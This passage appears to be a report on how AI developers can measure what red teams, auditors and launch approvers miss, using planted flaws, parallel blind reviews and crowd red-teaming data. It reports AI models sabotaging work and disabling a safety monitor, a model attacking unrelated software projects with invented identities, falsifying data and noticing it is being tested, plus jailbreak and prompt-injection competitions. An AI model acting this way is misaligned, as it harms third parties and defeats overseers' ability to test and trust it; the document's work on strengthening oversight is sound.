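Here *n* is the number of audits, *m* is the number per model, and ρ is the correlation between audits of the same model. With *n* = 72, *m* = 3 and ρ = 1, the effective number is 24. The 95% interval is 80% to 99%, whereas treating all 72 audits as independent would give 88% to 99%. A company that has three similar AI reviewers check the same 20 flaws could likewise count 20 tests as 60.

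A bigger problem is that natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted flaws but only 35% of the natural ones, the 21 natural flaws they found imply a total of 60, and 39 remain. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behaviour through narrow extra training changes only a small part of a model's internals, and auditors may find this easier to spot than a problem that developed more diffusely. People also plant only the kinds of flaw they can think of. Before April 2025, OpenAI's launch checks for GPT-4o didn't include a test for sycophancy, and a company that has overlooked a kind of flaw in its tests may well overlook it when planting flaws.

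Planted flaws can also be harder to catch than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues suggest that their models, which were deliberately designed to fool auditors, may be harder to catch than models that learn to hide their abilities without being designed to. We don't know whether tests with planted flaws overestimate or underestimate what reviewers would catch in a typical model, and the answer could differ from one kind of flaw to another.

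It would help to calculate a separate catch rate for each kind of flaw. In AuditBench, the agent whose only tool was chat caught the animal-welfare model in 60 of 64 runs, but it caught one version of the model that is sceptical of AI regulation in only 1 of 16. The average of the two rates can't be used to estimate how many problems of either kind remain. Catch rates also need to be separated by severity, because catching 14 of 20 flaws is a poor result if the six missed were the dangerous ones.

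### How many flaws to plant, and how often

Editors have done something similar with scientific papers. Schroter and colleagues (2008) added nine major and five minor errors to each of three papers and sent them to reviewers for the medical journal BMJ. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* reports that the 607 reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors. *Keep calm and carry on* gives averages of about 2.6 to 3 for the three papers, or around 30% of the major errors.

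Putting nine errors in one paper yields a lot of data from each reviewer, but it may also underestimate the share of errors reviewers can catch. A reviewer who has found two fatal errors has enough reason to reject the paper and may not look for a third. A red-teamer could stop for the same reason after finding one flaw that would block a release. A company that wants to know how thorough its red team is should therefore put only a few flaws in each model, or tell the team to keep looking after finding a serious flaw.

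A low catch rate can be hard to improve. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve their reports, though the trials varied too much to rule out a benefit. So a company whose reviewers miss many planted flaws shouldn't assume that training them will help.

How often flaws appear also matters, because people miss rare things more. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% raised misses from 7% to 30%. A company that plants flaws in half of what its reviewers see could therefore measure a catch rate of 93% when the rate in ordinary work is 70%. Experience doesn't seem to prevent this, since *Reducing the low-prevalence effect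 with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners miss rare targets too.

It is hard to keep planted flaws realistically rare when reviewers examine whole models. If one model in ten has a planted flaw, reviewers must examine 200 models to encounter 20 flaws, and no developer releases that many. But reviewers may see hundreds of test conversations or monitoring alerts in a week, and a company could plant a few bad ones among them. For whole models, it would be safer to treat the measured catch rate for serious flaws as an upper limit. This caution matters less for minor flaws, which are probably common in every model.

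Adding a second person may not solve the problem. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, and having two people search together did not help. The only remedy that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets and giving searchers feedback on their performance, but this also caused more false alarms. Cymek's pairs, who searched separately, found more rare letters than one person, so it may matter whether the two work together.

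*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) compares how often people's minds wandered when targets appeared in 10% or 50% of searches, and attributes most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. An observer can't tell a bored reviewer from one who is relying on a colleague, so an experiment on social shirking has to make flaws equally rare for everyone.

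### Telling reviewers that another check will follow

Seeded flaws can test social shirking directly even if they are easier to find than natural ones. If two groups of reviewers look for the same flaws but believe different things about later checks, the difficulty of the flaws can't explain why one group catches fewer. None of the tests described above varied these beliefs, so none tested social shirking directly.

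The experimenters would randomly split red-teamers into two groups with the same models, tools and time limit. They would tell one group that its review is the last check, and the other that a second team will test the same models for the same kinds of flaw. Specifying "the same kinds" keeps red-teamers from assuming that the second team will look for something else. Everyone could stop before the time limit, because red-teamers may shirk by stopping early.

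Someone who doesn't know which group a report came from should then score it, counting the seeded flaws found and the false alarms. The experimenters should also record how long each person worked and which planned tests they skipped. They should tell people the truth as far as possible, so a second team should really test the models for the second group. Using models with planted flaws would still involve some deception, so red-teamers could agree in advance that an occasional model will be a test, without knowing which one.

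If a lone reviewer catches 70% of the flaws, how many reviews would it take to detect a fall to 55%? The usual formula for the number in each group is

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ = 0.70, p₂ = 0.55 and p̄ is their average, 0.625. The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The answer is about 163 flaw-reviews per group, where a flaw-review is one reviewer's chance to find one flaw. Detecting a fall to only 63% would take about 710.

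The results for each planted flaw have to be independent, but the results for nine flaws reviewed by one person are not, because a careful person tends to find more of all of them. The BMJ experiment gives a rough idea of how much this matters. For one of its papers, the standard deviation in the number of major errors found was 1.9. It would have been about 1.4 if every reviewer had been equally likely to find each error. This implies a correlation of about 0.12 between a reviewer finding one error and finding another, so nine errors provided about as much information as four or five independent ones.

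If red-teamers vary as much, an experiment with nine flaws per person would need about 36 people in each group. Raising the number of flaws to 20 would reduce this only to about 27. The Berlin inspection experiments had about 20 people per group, so a company with a large red team, or two companies together, could probably run an experiment of this size. They should spread the flaws over several models, since a result from one odd model might not apply to others.

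A fall to 55% would be clear evidence of social shirking, but a second review would still help. Two independent reviewers who each catch 55% of the flaws together catch 80%, compared with 70% for one working alone. If neither relaxed, they would catch 91%. A third group, whose members expect to hear which flaws they missed, could show whether feedback restores the lost effort, as it seemed to in the control-room experiments.

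People who know they are in an experiment may hide any tendency to shirk, as Bunn pointed out about guards in mock attacks. It would therefore be better to run the test during ordinary work over several months. If a single, well-advertised exercise found no shirking, that would be weak evidence that nobody relaxes during a real launch.

Researchers could run a version with AI agents much sooner, because AuditBench's models and investigator agent are public. They could add a sentence to the agent's instructions saying that another auditor will follow, then compare the agent's catch rate on each model with and without that sentence. Sixteen runs per model would give 896 runs in each condition, though far fewer would be independent. The result would apply only to agents, but they do a growing share of this work.

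### Testing launch approvers

A red team's catch rate doesn't show whether anyone acts on what the team finds. If a red team catches 70% of serious flaws and the launch approver acts on 80% of those, the two together stop only 56%. Yet none of these tests included the people who approve releases.

Treutlein and colleagues found that the automated agent's summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage for all three saboteurs. But for two of them, the agent's overall report didn't identify the model as a saboteur, and their average scores looked no worse than those of the benign models. The evidence was hard to pick out among thousands of conversations, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour. Bowman caught these two models by reading the conversations with the highest scores. An executive who read only the overall report would have had little reason to stop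 either one.

A company could test its approvers by planting flaws in the paperwork. It could give them a report that describes a serious flaw on page 30 but omits it from the summary, to see whether they read that far. Another report could list "no serious problems" after three days of testing, with most of the planned tests not yet run. A careful approver should ask for more testing even if the model turns out to be fine. The company should record each approver's decision, which documents they opened, and what questions they asked.

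The same random assignment would work here. Some approvers would learn that a board committee will examine the decision before launch, and others would learn that it won't.

A company has few approvers and few launches, so it can run only a few of these tests. An executive who passes five out of five could still have a true catch rate as low as 57%. The tests can't measure a catch rate precisely unless several companies pool their results, but they are still useful for revealing gross failures, such as an approver who signs without opening the report.

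### Gaming, wasted time and escaped models

Reviewers may learn to look for signs that a flaw was planted instead of signs of danger. Taylor and colleagues guarded against this by also training odd behaviors into some harmless models, so that evidence of extra training didn't prove a model was hiding its abilities. Managers can also game the test by planting easy flaws and boasting about the catch rate. It would be better if someone who gains nothing from a high catch rate chose the flaws, and if the company retired each flaw after use.

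Small oversights can alert reviewers to planted flaws. Before their first audit, Liu and Yang noticed that their software's error messages revealed the layer of code that added the flaws. They fixed this, and afterwards checked every request GPT-6 Astra had made to see whether it had tried to look inside that layer. Human reviewers could similarly discover a planted flaw from a file name or a colleague's calendar.

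Occasional tests could also teach people to ignore real problems. An employee who sees a model disable a safety monitor might assume it is another exercise and carry on. Reviewers therefore need to treat every finding as real until the person who planted the flaws says otherwise, and that person has to be available at short notice.

These tests can take a lot of time. Taylor and colleagues allowed 160 person-hours for the first phase of their main test, or four people working full-time for a week. OpenAI's preparedness team had only a week to test GPT-4o, so an exercise of that size would have been a serious burden during the launch. Companies could run large tests between releases and smaller ones during them. Smaller tests are feasible, as Treutlein and colleagues' audit took only two hours of an auditor's time once the automated conversations were ready.

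The most serious risk is that someone uses a planted model for real work. Treutlein and colleagues made their saboteurs from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that knew about Anthropic's internal systems, and in one test conversation a saboteur disabled a safety monitor it was supposed to repair. An employee who picked the wrong model from a menu could have given it a real monitor to repair. Anthropic also uses Claude models to generate training data, so a saboteur used there by mistake could affect later models.

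Liu and Yang reduced this risk by putting each flaw in the software between the model and the auditor, which left the underlying model clean. A company could do something similar with a language model by giving it hidden instructions, but reviewers who can inspect all of the model's input would find them easily. If the flaw has to be in the model itself, the company can keep the altered copy on separate machines, set its release system to reject that copy, and delete it after the test. It can also plant a harmless stand-in for a dangerous ability, such as a willingness to give the recipe for a fictional poison.

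## Separate teams testing the same model without seeing each other's results

A company can also estimate what its reviewers miss by having two teams test the same model and comparing the flaws they find. This method doesn't require planting flaws, but it works only if neither team sees the other's results while testing.

### The two arrangements step by step

Suppose a company has two red teams, A and B, and ten working days until it must decide on a release.

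| Step | Blind parallel review | Sequential review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Both teams get the same copy of the model for all ten days | A has days 1 to 5, B has days 6 to 10 |
| Sharing | Both get the same instructions, but no findings | B gets A's report and test records |
| Merging | A coordinator combines the reports once both are in | B adds to A's report while working |
| Fixes | Neither team tests them, unless the company adds another round | B can test whatever the company repaired after day 5 |

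The main reason to keep the teams apart is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to whatever they hear first. Reading an earlier audit may have had this effect on the AuditBench agents, which then missed flaws they would otherwise have caught. Separate teams can also work at the same time instead of taking turns, which gives each team more time before a fixed deadline. If a flaw takes one team an average of ten working days to find, two independent teams will find it 86% of the time with ten days each, but only 63% with five. The longer tests take twice as many working hours, and the teams spend some of them finding the same flaws.

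Sequential review avoids the duplication and lets testers build on earlier findings. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a case where building on earlier findings mattered. In July 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and could take remote control of the computers the agent had access to in that session. The attack worked about half the time. One team made all these discoveries. If one blind team had found the security flaws and another the hijacking trick, both might have reported theirs as minor, and nobody would have tried combining them until someone read both reports.

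A later team can also test the company's fixes. Parallel teams have to work on a frozen copy of the model to test the same thing, so neither sees the fixed version. The fixes can still be untested at release. Transformer reported, for example, that AISI couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards.

Hiding teams' results from each other doesn't by itself prevent social shirking, because a team can relax just from knowing that another team is testing the same model. In the Berlin experiments, checking dropped most clearly among people who worked at the same time as a partner. A company that separates its teams to prevent anchoring therefore still needs another way to maintain their effort.

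### How often two separate panels disagree

The best data on blind parallel review come from academic publishing. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, randomly picked 10% of the submitted papers and sent each to two independent committees (NeurIPS, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about whether to accept 23% of these papers. About half of the conference's list of accepted papers would have changed if it had repeated the review.

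The two figures describe the same disagreement, though the second sounds much worse. If the committees disagreed on 23 papers in 100, each accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected. That is about half of the papers a committee accepted, if it accepted about 23 in total. Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers by lottery would have disagreed on about 35% of all papers, so the real committees agreed more often than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin.

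Red teams should disagree less than this about whether a given flaw is real, because one team can give the other a working attack to try. The NeurIPS result is more relevant to the people who weigh the findings, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. If a second, equally qualified group would often decide differently, a sign-off depends partly on who was in the group, and a company with only one group can't tell how much.

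According to NeurIPS, when its two committees disagreed about a paper, the conference accepted it unless someone had found a fatal flaw. This let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected and kept out four that one committee had accepted. For a model release, a serious flaw found by either team should be enough to delay the launch. This rule produces more false alarms than relying on one team. If each team wrongly objects to 10% of safe models, and their mistakes are independent, at least one team will object to 19% of them, so someone has to confirm an objection before it delays a launch.

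The authors were the most likely to break the separation because they heard from both committees. Just before the first reviews came out, the organisers told them about the experiment and asked them to answer each set of reviews independently and keep the experiment confidential. An AI developer also hears from both teams. If its engineers patch the model after A's first message, or ask B a question that hints at what A found, B's testing is no longer blind to A's results.

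### Estimating what neither team found

Say that team A finds 24 flaws, team B finds 18, and 9 are on both lists. B found 9 of A's 24, or 37.5%. If B also found 37.5% of all the flaws in the model, the total is

18 / 0.375 = 48

which is the same as (24 × 18) / 9. Together the teams found 24 + 18 − 9 = 33 different flaws, so an estimated 15 are left. Ecologists count the fish in a lake this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next.

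The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, which is partly luck. If the model had 48 flaws and the teams searched independently, the overlap would fall between 6 and 12 about 96% of the time. An overlap of 12 gives an estimated total of 36 flaws, with 6 still unfound, while an overlap of 6 gives 72, with 36 unfound. A launch approver who hears only "about 15 remain" will overestimate how much the company knows.

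The estimated total also depends on what counts as the same flaw. Team A might report that the model writes malware for a user who claims to be a novelist, and Team B that it does so for a user who claims to be a teacher. Counting these as one flaw raises the overlap from 9 to 10 and lowers the estimated total from 48 to about 43. The person who decides which findings match shouldn't belong to either team or have a stake in the launch, and should write down the matching rule before seeing the lists.

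The more serious problem arises when the teams use the same methods. Suppose both start with the same automated tests, which make 8 of the model's 72 flaws easy to find, while the other 64 are hard to find.

| Kind of flaw | In the model | A finds | B finds | Both find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Hard | 64 | 16 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 72 | 24 | 18 | 9 |

The totals for A, B and the overlap are the same as before, so the formula still gives 48 flaws, with 15 not yet found. But the model has 72 flaws, and 39 have not been found. The teams searched independently within each kind of flaw. The estimate is too low because A's list is full of easy flaws, which B was likely to find too. B found 37.5% of the flaws on A's list but only 25% of all the flaws in the model.

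Flaws that neither team could have found don't affect the estimate. If both teams test only in English, their lists will be the same whether the model has no flaws that appear only in Swahili or a hundred. When two teams work in similar ways, the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

Specialisation causes the opposite error. A biologist and a cybersecurity expert will have few findings in common however thorough they are, so the formula will overestimate the number of undiscovered flaws. The estimate makes sense only where the teams have the same assignment. The outside organisations embedded at OpenAI mostly have different assignments, so comparing their lists would reveal little about what they missed.

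Even a rough overlap is useful for keeping up effort because it gives each team its own score, and this kind of individual feedback seemed to keep up effort in the control-room experiments. Team A found 9 of B's 18 flaws, or 50%, and B found 37.5% of A's. Shared methods inflate both percentages, but a team that made little effort would still stand out for missing most of what the other found.

### How dependence weakens a second check

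Engineers who study human error at nuclear plants have a standard way to allow for people making the same mistakes. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann set it out in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If each of two people has probability *p* of missing something, then once the first has missed it, the second misses it with probability

(1 + kp) / (k + 1)

where k is 19 for low dependence, 6 for moderate and 1 for high. At moderate dependence, this amounts to a one-in-seven chance that the second person simply repeats the first one's miss, and a six-in-seven chance that they work independently. At high dependence the chance of repeating the miss is one in two.

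With two reviewers who each miss 20% of flaws, the results are as follows.

| Dependence | Second misses what the first missed | Both miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20% | 4% |
| Low | 24% | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| High | 60% | 12% |
| Complete | 100% | 20% |

At high dependence, a second reviewer still helps but lets through three times as many flaws as an independent one would. However skilful both reviewers are, the second at this level of dependence misses more than half of the flaws that got past the first, even if each alone would miss only one in a hundred.

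The handbook's levels are conventions, and an analyst picks one by judging how closely two people's work is connected. Nobody derived them from AI testing. But Kim, Yoon and colleagues' study of AI reviewers of scientific papers allows a rough comparison. One AI reviewer missed 64% of the human reviewers' well-founded criticisms. If each later reviewer were highly dependent, three would miss

0.64 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 43%

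and raise 57%. The real figure was 59%, so on this measure the three behaved almost like highly dependent reviewers, even though they had not read each other's criticisms. Blinding stops one reviewer from influencing another during the review, but it can't undo what they already had in common.

The Berlin pairs who searched for rare letters without seeing each other's results did better, with no sign that one person's misses depended on the other's. But the task was simple, and people missed letters mostly through lapses of attention, which two people rarely have at the same moment. Red-teamers who all learned from the same published attacks are probably less independent than those pairs but more independent than the AI reviewers.

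A company could measure how dependent two teams are by planting known flaws in the model and checking how many of the flaws team A missed were also missed by team B. Suppose A misses 20 flaws and B misses 12 of those, or 60%. If B missed only 20% of all the planted flaws, the two teams are highly dependent, and the company would do better to give one of them different tools than to hire a third team like them.

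### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Most arrangements between developers and outsiders have been wholly or partly sequential. The most openly sequential ones are METR's reviews of Anthropic's written arguments that its models are unlikely to sabotage people's work.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that misaligned actions by Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe. Two other Anthropic researchers wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an independent one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts and other material for its review.

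METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the risk and distinguished this kind of review from one in which an outsider builds a case for risk or safety independently. Starting from Anthropic's case let METR compare the public text with what Anthropic had redacted, which an outsider who hadn't seen that case could not have done. The disadvantage is that Anthropic decided how to structure the argument. A reviewer can test each step of a finished argument fairly easily, but may find it harder to notice a step that nobody thought to include.

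A sequential check can cover revisions as well as the original report. In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the 11 February version and one of a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March (METR, 2026). An appendix to each review describes how the two versions differ. METR expected the public report to be updated along the lines of the revision, and promised to update its review if further changes materially affected its opinions. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence in the revised version generally clear but thought that more analysis would improve the report in some places. In May, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automating AI research in the same two stages.

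METR rechecked a document, though. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 on 5 February, before the date of either version of it, so these reviews could improve the company's reasoning and later decisions but could not hold back that launch.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In early summer 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to run their in-house alignment tests on each other's models, and both published their findings on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes tests for sycophancy, self-preservation and willingness to help people misuse the model, among other things, with some external safeguards switched off. According to VentureBeat, both companies found that reasoning models such as o3 and Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse.

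Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. This was a good way to reduce correlated misses, since each company's models faced tests that a rival had designed. But it wasn't blind parallel review, because it didn't produce two sets of findings about the same model to compare. The companies published on the same day, but they could have exchanged drafts first, so the timing doesn't establish that they worked without knowledge of each other's results.

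The models were also already public, so no launch depended on the outcome. By publication, OpenAI (2025) had launched GPT-5 and reported that it improved substantially in areas including sycophancy. Anthropic's exercise had not tested GPT-5.

### Three teams and GPT-6 Astra

The tests of GPT-6 Astra before its September 2026 release come closer to parallel review. OpenAI, AISI and Apollo Research each used different tests to examine how the model behaved when it could break rules or deceive people.

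OpenAI took the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted an easier target nearby that the model had no permission to attack. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target 55.4% of the time, while the newer model, Astra, never attacked it. OpenAI concluded from its whole set of tests that Astra was better aligned than Sol.

AISI also gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Astra attacked software projects that weren't part of the exercise. It invented identities to deceive their developers and tried to slip in malicious code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives AISI's published figures. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and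 GPT-5.5 in none.

OpenAI's test made Astra look much safer than its predecessor, and AISI's made it look more dangerous. Both results can be right, because a model can leave a planted target alone and still misuse an internet connection. Anyone who had seen only one of them would have had a very incomplete picture of Astra's behavior. If AISI had read OpenAI's result first, it might have considered Astra's respect for boundaries settled and tested something else.

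Neither test is conclusive. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be a simulation, and AISI doesn't know how much this affected Astra's behaviour. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that are meant to block such attacks. When AISI told Astra more explicitly to stay off the internet, the behaviour fell from 60 of 499 runs to 2 of 500 in the results OpenAI published.

Apollo tested a nearly final version of Astra for three days. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This seems to support OpenAI's view, but Apollo declined to treat it as substantial evidence because the testing period was short and Astra showed awareness of being tested in 41% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings.

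OpenAI had AISI's main findings by 3 September, when it announced the release, because they appear in the system card published that day and OpenAI's list of later changes to the card doesn't mention them. It isn't clear how much earlier OpenAI received them. The timing matters because a finding that arrives the day before a launch can do little more than delay it, whereas one that arrives two weeks before can lead to more training. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the card, so OpenAI went ahead before AISI had worked out what its result meant.

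AISI's post followed on 28 September, according to its list of publications. The post's figure of 29.2% is well above the 12% in the card. The follow-up experiments may explain the difference, or AISI may have counted or prompted differently.

These tests were separate but not necessarily blind. In its account of them, OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI or Apollo had seen its internal results. AISI based its test on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects, so it had a source of ideas besides OpenAI's findings. The table compares the arrangements.

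| Arrangement | What the second group worked from | Blind? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | The same papers, with separate reviews | Yes |
| CAISI on ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | Early access, then the released product | Not established |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | The other company's public models | Not established |
| METR on Anthropic's reports, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic's own drafts | No |
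| AISI and Apollo on GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Pre-release versions of the model | Not established |

(The four teams that searched a specially trained model for a hidden objective were in a research exercise, and no launch depended on them.)

None of the AI arrangements in the table yields an overlap estimate, which would require two teams with the same assignment to publish lists of individual flaws. AISI and OpenAI reported how often Astra misbehaved in different situations, and those rates can't be matched with each other.

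Outside testers can also end up evaluating a version that the public never gets. AISI later tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which solved AISI's most advanced hacking test in just over five hours. AISI had expected the test to remain useful for months. It published this result two weeks after OpenAI released the model. OpenAI replied that the released version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That may well be true, but the reply doesn't show who outside the company had tested those safeguards.

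### Working apart first and together afterwards

A company can use both arrangements in one testing window. With 20 working days, for example, its teams could test in parallel first and then in sequence.

For the first ten days, A and B test the same frozen copy separately. Each then files a dated report that lists its findings, the tests it ran and the tests it skipped. If either team finds an immediate danger, such as a model attacking real systems, it at once tells the developer's security staff, who keep it from the other team as far as they safely can. Except in such emergencies, the developer doesn't patch the frozen copy or discuss findings with either team.

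On days 11 and 12, a coordinator from neither team matches the two lists, scores each team against the other and estimates how many flaws remain. Over the next three days, the teams read each other's reports and look for attacks that combine their findings, as CAISI did with ChatGPT Agent. Meanwhile, the developer fixes the flaws the teams have already found.

In the last five days, both teams test the repaired model. It makes sense for each team to retest the flaws the other found. The team that found a flaw will naturally rerun the attack that worked before, which the developer may have blocked without fixing the weakness behind it. The other team is less attached to the original wording and may attack the same weakness differently. If the retest finds a serious new flaw, the company needs another round of repair and retesting, so it has to be willing to move the release date.

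The joint retest could itself encourage shirking, since both teams know during the first ten days that they will test the model again. This is one reason to score the first reports before either team opens the other's. The scores should stand even if a team finds much more later.

Twenty days is more than most outside testers have had with recent models, but a shorter version can keep part of the benefit. If two teams have only a week, they can work apart for the first three days, when anchoring would most affect where they look, and then pool their findings. It is even easier for the members of a safety review group to work separately at first. Before they meet, each member can read the test results and write down whether the model has crossed a threshold, and why. A launch approver would learn more from five "no" answers written separately than from one spoken "no" that four others then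 agreed with.

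## What crowds and multiple vendors leave untested

A crowd of testers can miss the same things that two similar red teams would miss. Adding testers closes a coverage gap (a kind of harm, user, language or use that no tester examined) only if someone tests something different. In the largest public red-teaming exercises, a few people often did much of the work, or participants concentrated on the same areas.

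### Four large exercises

A crowd can divide red-teaming work unevenly. In an early exercise described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic paid 324 American crowdworkers to get its models to say harmful things. About 50 of them made about 80% of the 38,961 attacks, or an average of roughly 620 each, compared with 28 for everyone else.

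Most of the workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour. Some reused a single template, asking for insulting words for one group after another. Ganguli and colleagues reanalysed their data to account for the most prolific workers, and their main comparisons between models held up, but no reanalysis could show how the models would have responded to attacks that nobody tried.

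The crowd's data lacked some obvious attacks. Anthropic had trained the models partly on computer code, yet the researchers saw no attempts to get harmful code out of them. Anthropic's staff also got a model to produce offensive content by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack that was also missing from the data. The instructions probably contributed to these gaps. The researchers could have suggested attacks involving code, but kept the instructions open to encourage creativity. They also told workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for disturbing material. This protected the workers, but may be one reason attacks about terrorism and child abuse were less common.

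Even when someone did test an area, people often disagreed about the result. Three reviewers rated the success of 1,000 of the attacks from 0 to 4. Their agreement with each other and with each attack's author was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. An area also isn't covered until someone who would recognise a failure has tested it. Some workers had asked for bomb-making instructions, and the researchers didn't know whether those workers could tell a working answer from a useless one.

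The DEF CON hacker conference held a much more public exercise in August 2023. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report that 2,244 people had 17,469 conversations with AI models over two and a half days. Judges accepted 2,702 of their 6,384 submissions. Participants could choose among 21 challenges. Getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number attracted 2,350 conversations, while showing that a model had overcorrected for a minority group attracted 191. An equal split would have given each challenge about 830.

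The participants included 220 community college students and others from organisations that early AI development had traditionally left out, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*. So recruiting a broader group doesn't by itself spread people evenly across topics.

Points may not explain the uneven split either. The broadcaster KQED reported that participants could earn 20 points for false claims about political history and 50 for bias against a group. Yet the political challenge drew 741 conversations, and the two that fit the description of bias drew 773 and 720. Ease may have mattered more, since anyone can see when a model has revealed a card number, whereas showing overcorrection meant comparing a model's answers about a majority and a minority group.

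The security company Gray Swan AI later ran two competitions to attack AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the first, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models. They succeeded more than 62,000 times, against every model and in all 44 scenarios the organisers had written. The competition covered this fixed list very thoroughly but provided little information about harms outside it.

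Its $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed, and being the first to succeed. A prize for being first gives people a reason to try scenarios that nobody has broken, but a prize for the number of successes rewards repeating whatever works. If attacks succeed 10% of the time in one area and 0.1% of the time in another, someone paid per success would earn, on average, 100 times as much per attempt in the first area.

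Prizes can also reward participants for fooling the automated judge. One agent was forbidden to speak French, and a participant passed the check by getting it to say "week-end" 100 times, though the word is nearly the same in English.

The second competition had 464 participants. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded and that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also looked for attacks that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and found five families of them. In four of the five, a single person wrote every attack. The largest family worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so a large number of successes may reflect only a few ideas.

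| Exercise | Testers | Attempts | Spread of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 324 | 38,961 | About 50 people made about 80% |
| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 17,469 conversations | 191 to 2,350 per challenge |
| Zou and colleagues | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 per person on average |
| Dziemian and colleagues | 464 | 271,588 | A few skilled people had outsized influence |

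### How uneven effort hides a rare flaw

Suppose that a flaw appears once in every 1,000 relevant attempts. The probability that *n* independent attempts reveal it is

1 − 0.999^n

If testers make 10,000 attempts but only 50 in the area that contains the flaw, they have a 5% chance of finding it. With 500 attempts in that area, the chance is 39%. A 95% chance takes about 3,000 attempts, so 10,000 attempts would cover only three areas that well.

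The total number of flaws found is a poor guide to such gaps. Suppose there are 20 areas, each with one flaw of this kind. Testers who make 500 attempts in each area will find about 7.9 of the 20 flaws on average. If they instead make 950 attempts in each of ten areas and 50 in each of the others, they will find about 6.6, of which only about 0.5 will come from the ten neglected areas. An executive who compares the totals could easily conclude that the two exercises were about equally thorough.

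If each DEF CON conversation counts as one attempt, the credit card challenge would have had a 90% chance of revealing such a flaw, and the overcorrection challenge a 17% chance. The chances for any one model would have been lower, because participants divided their conversations among several models.

Coverage of individual languages was probably worse. A single DEF CON challenge asked people to get a model to do something harmful in another language that it wouldn't do in English, and it attracted 414 conversations. If participants had divided these equally among ten languages, the roughly 41 conversations in each language would have had a 4% chance of revealing the flaw.

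Flaws may be easiest to find in some of these neglected languages. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, compares an English attack that took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques with a Khmer attack that worked immediately with a simple question. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a few attempts in an untested language could be more useful than thousands of extra attempts in English.

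The same calculation applies to the best result in Gray Swan's second competition. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios and found no successful attack in 24 of them. At the average of 324 attempts per scenario, they would have a 72% chance of missing a flaw that one attempt in 1,000 exposes. The model resisted attacks much better than its competitors did, but those 24 scenarios aren't necessarily safe.

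The formula assumes that each attempt is a fresh chance to find the flaw. If 500 attempts all adapt a template that can't trigger it, the chance of finding it is zero. A company that counts attempts should also count the different approaches people tried.

### Why people leave the same areas alone

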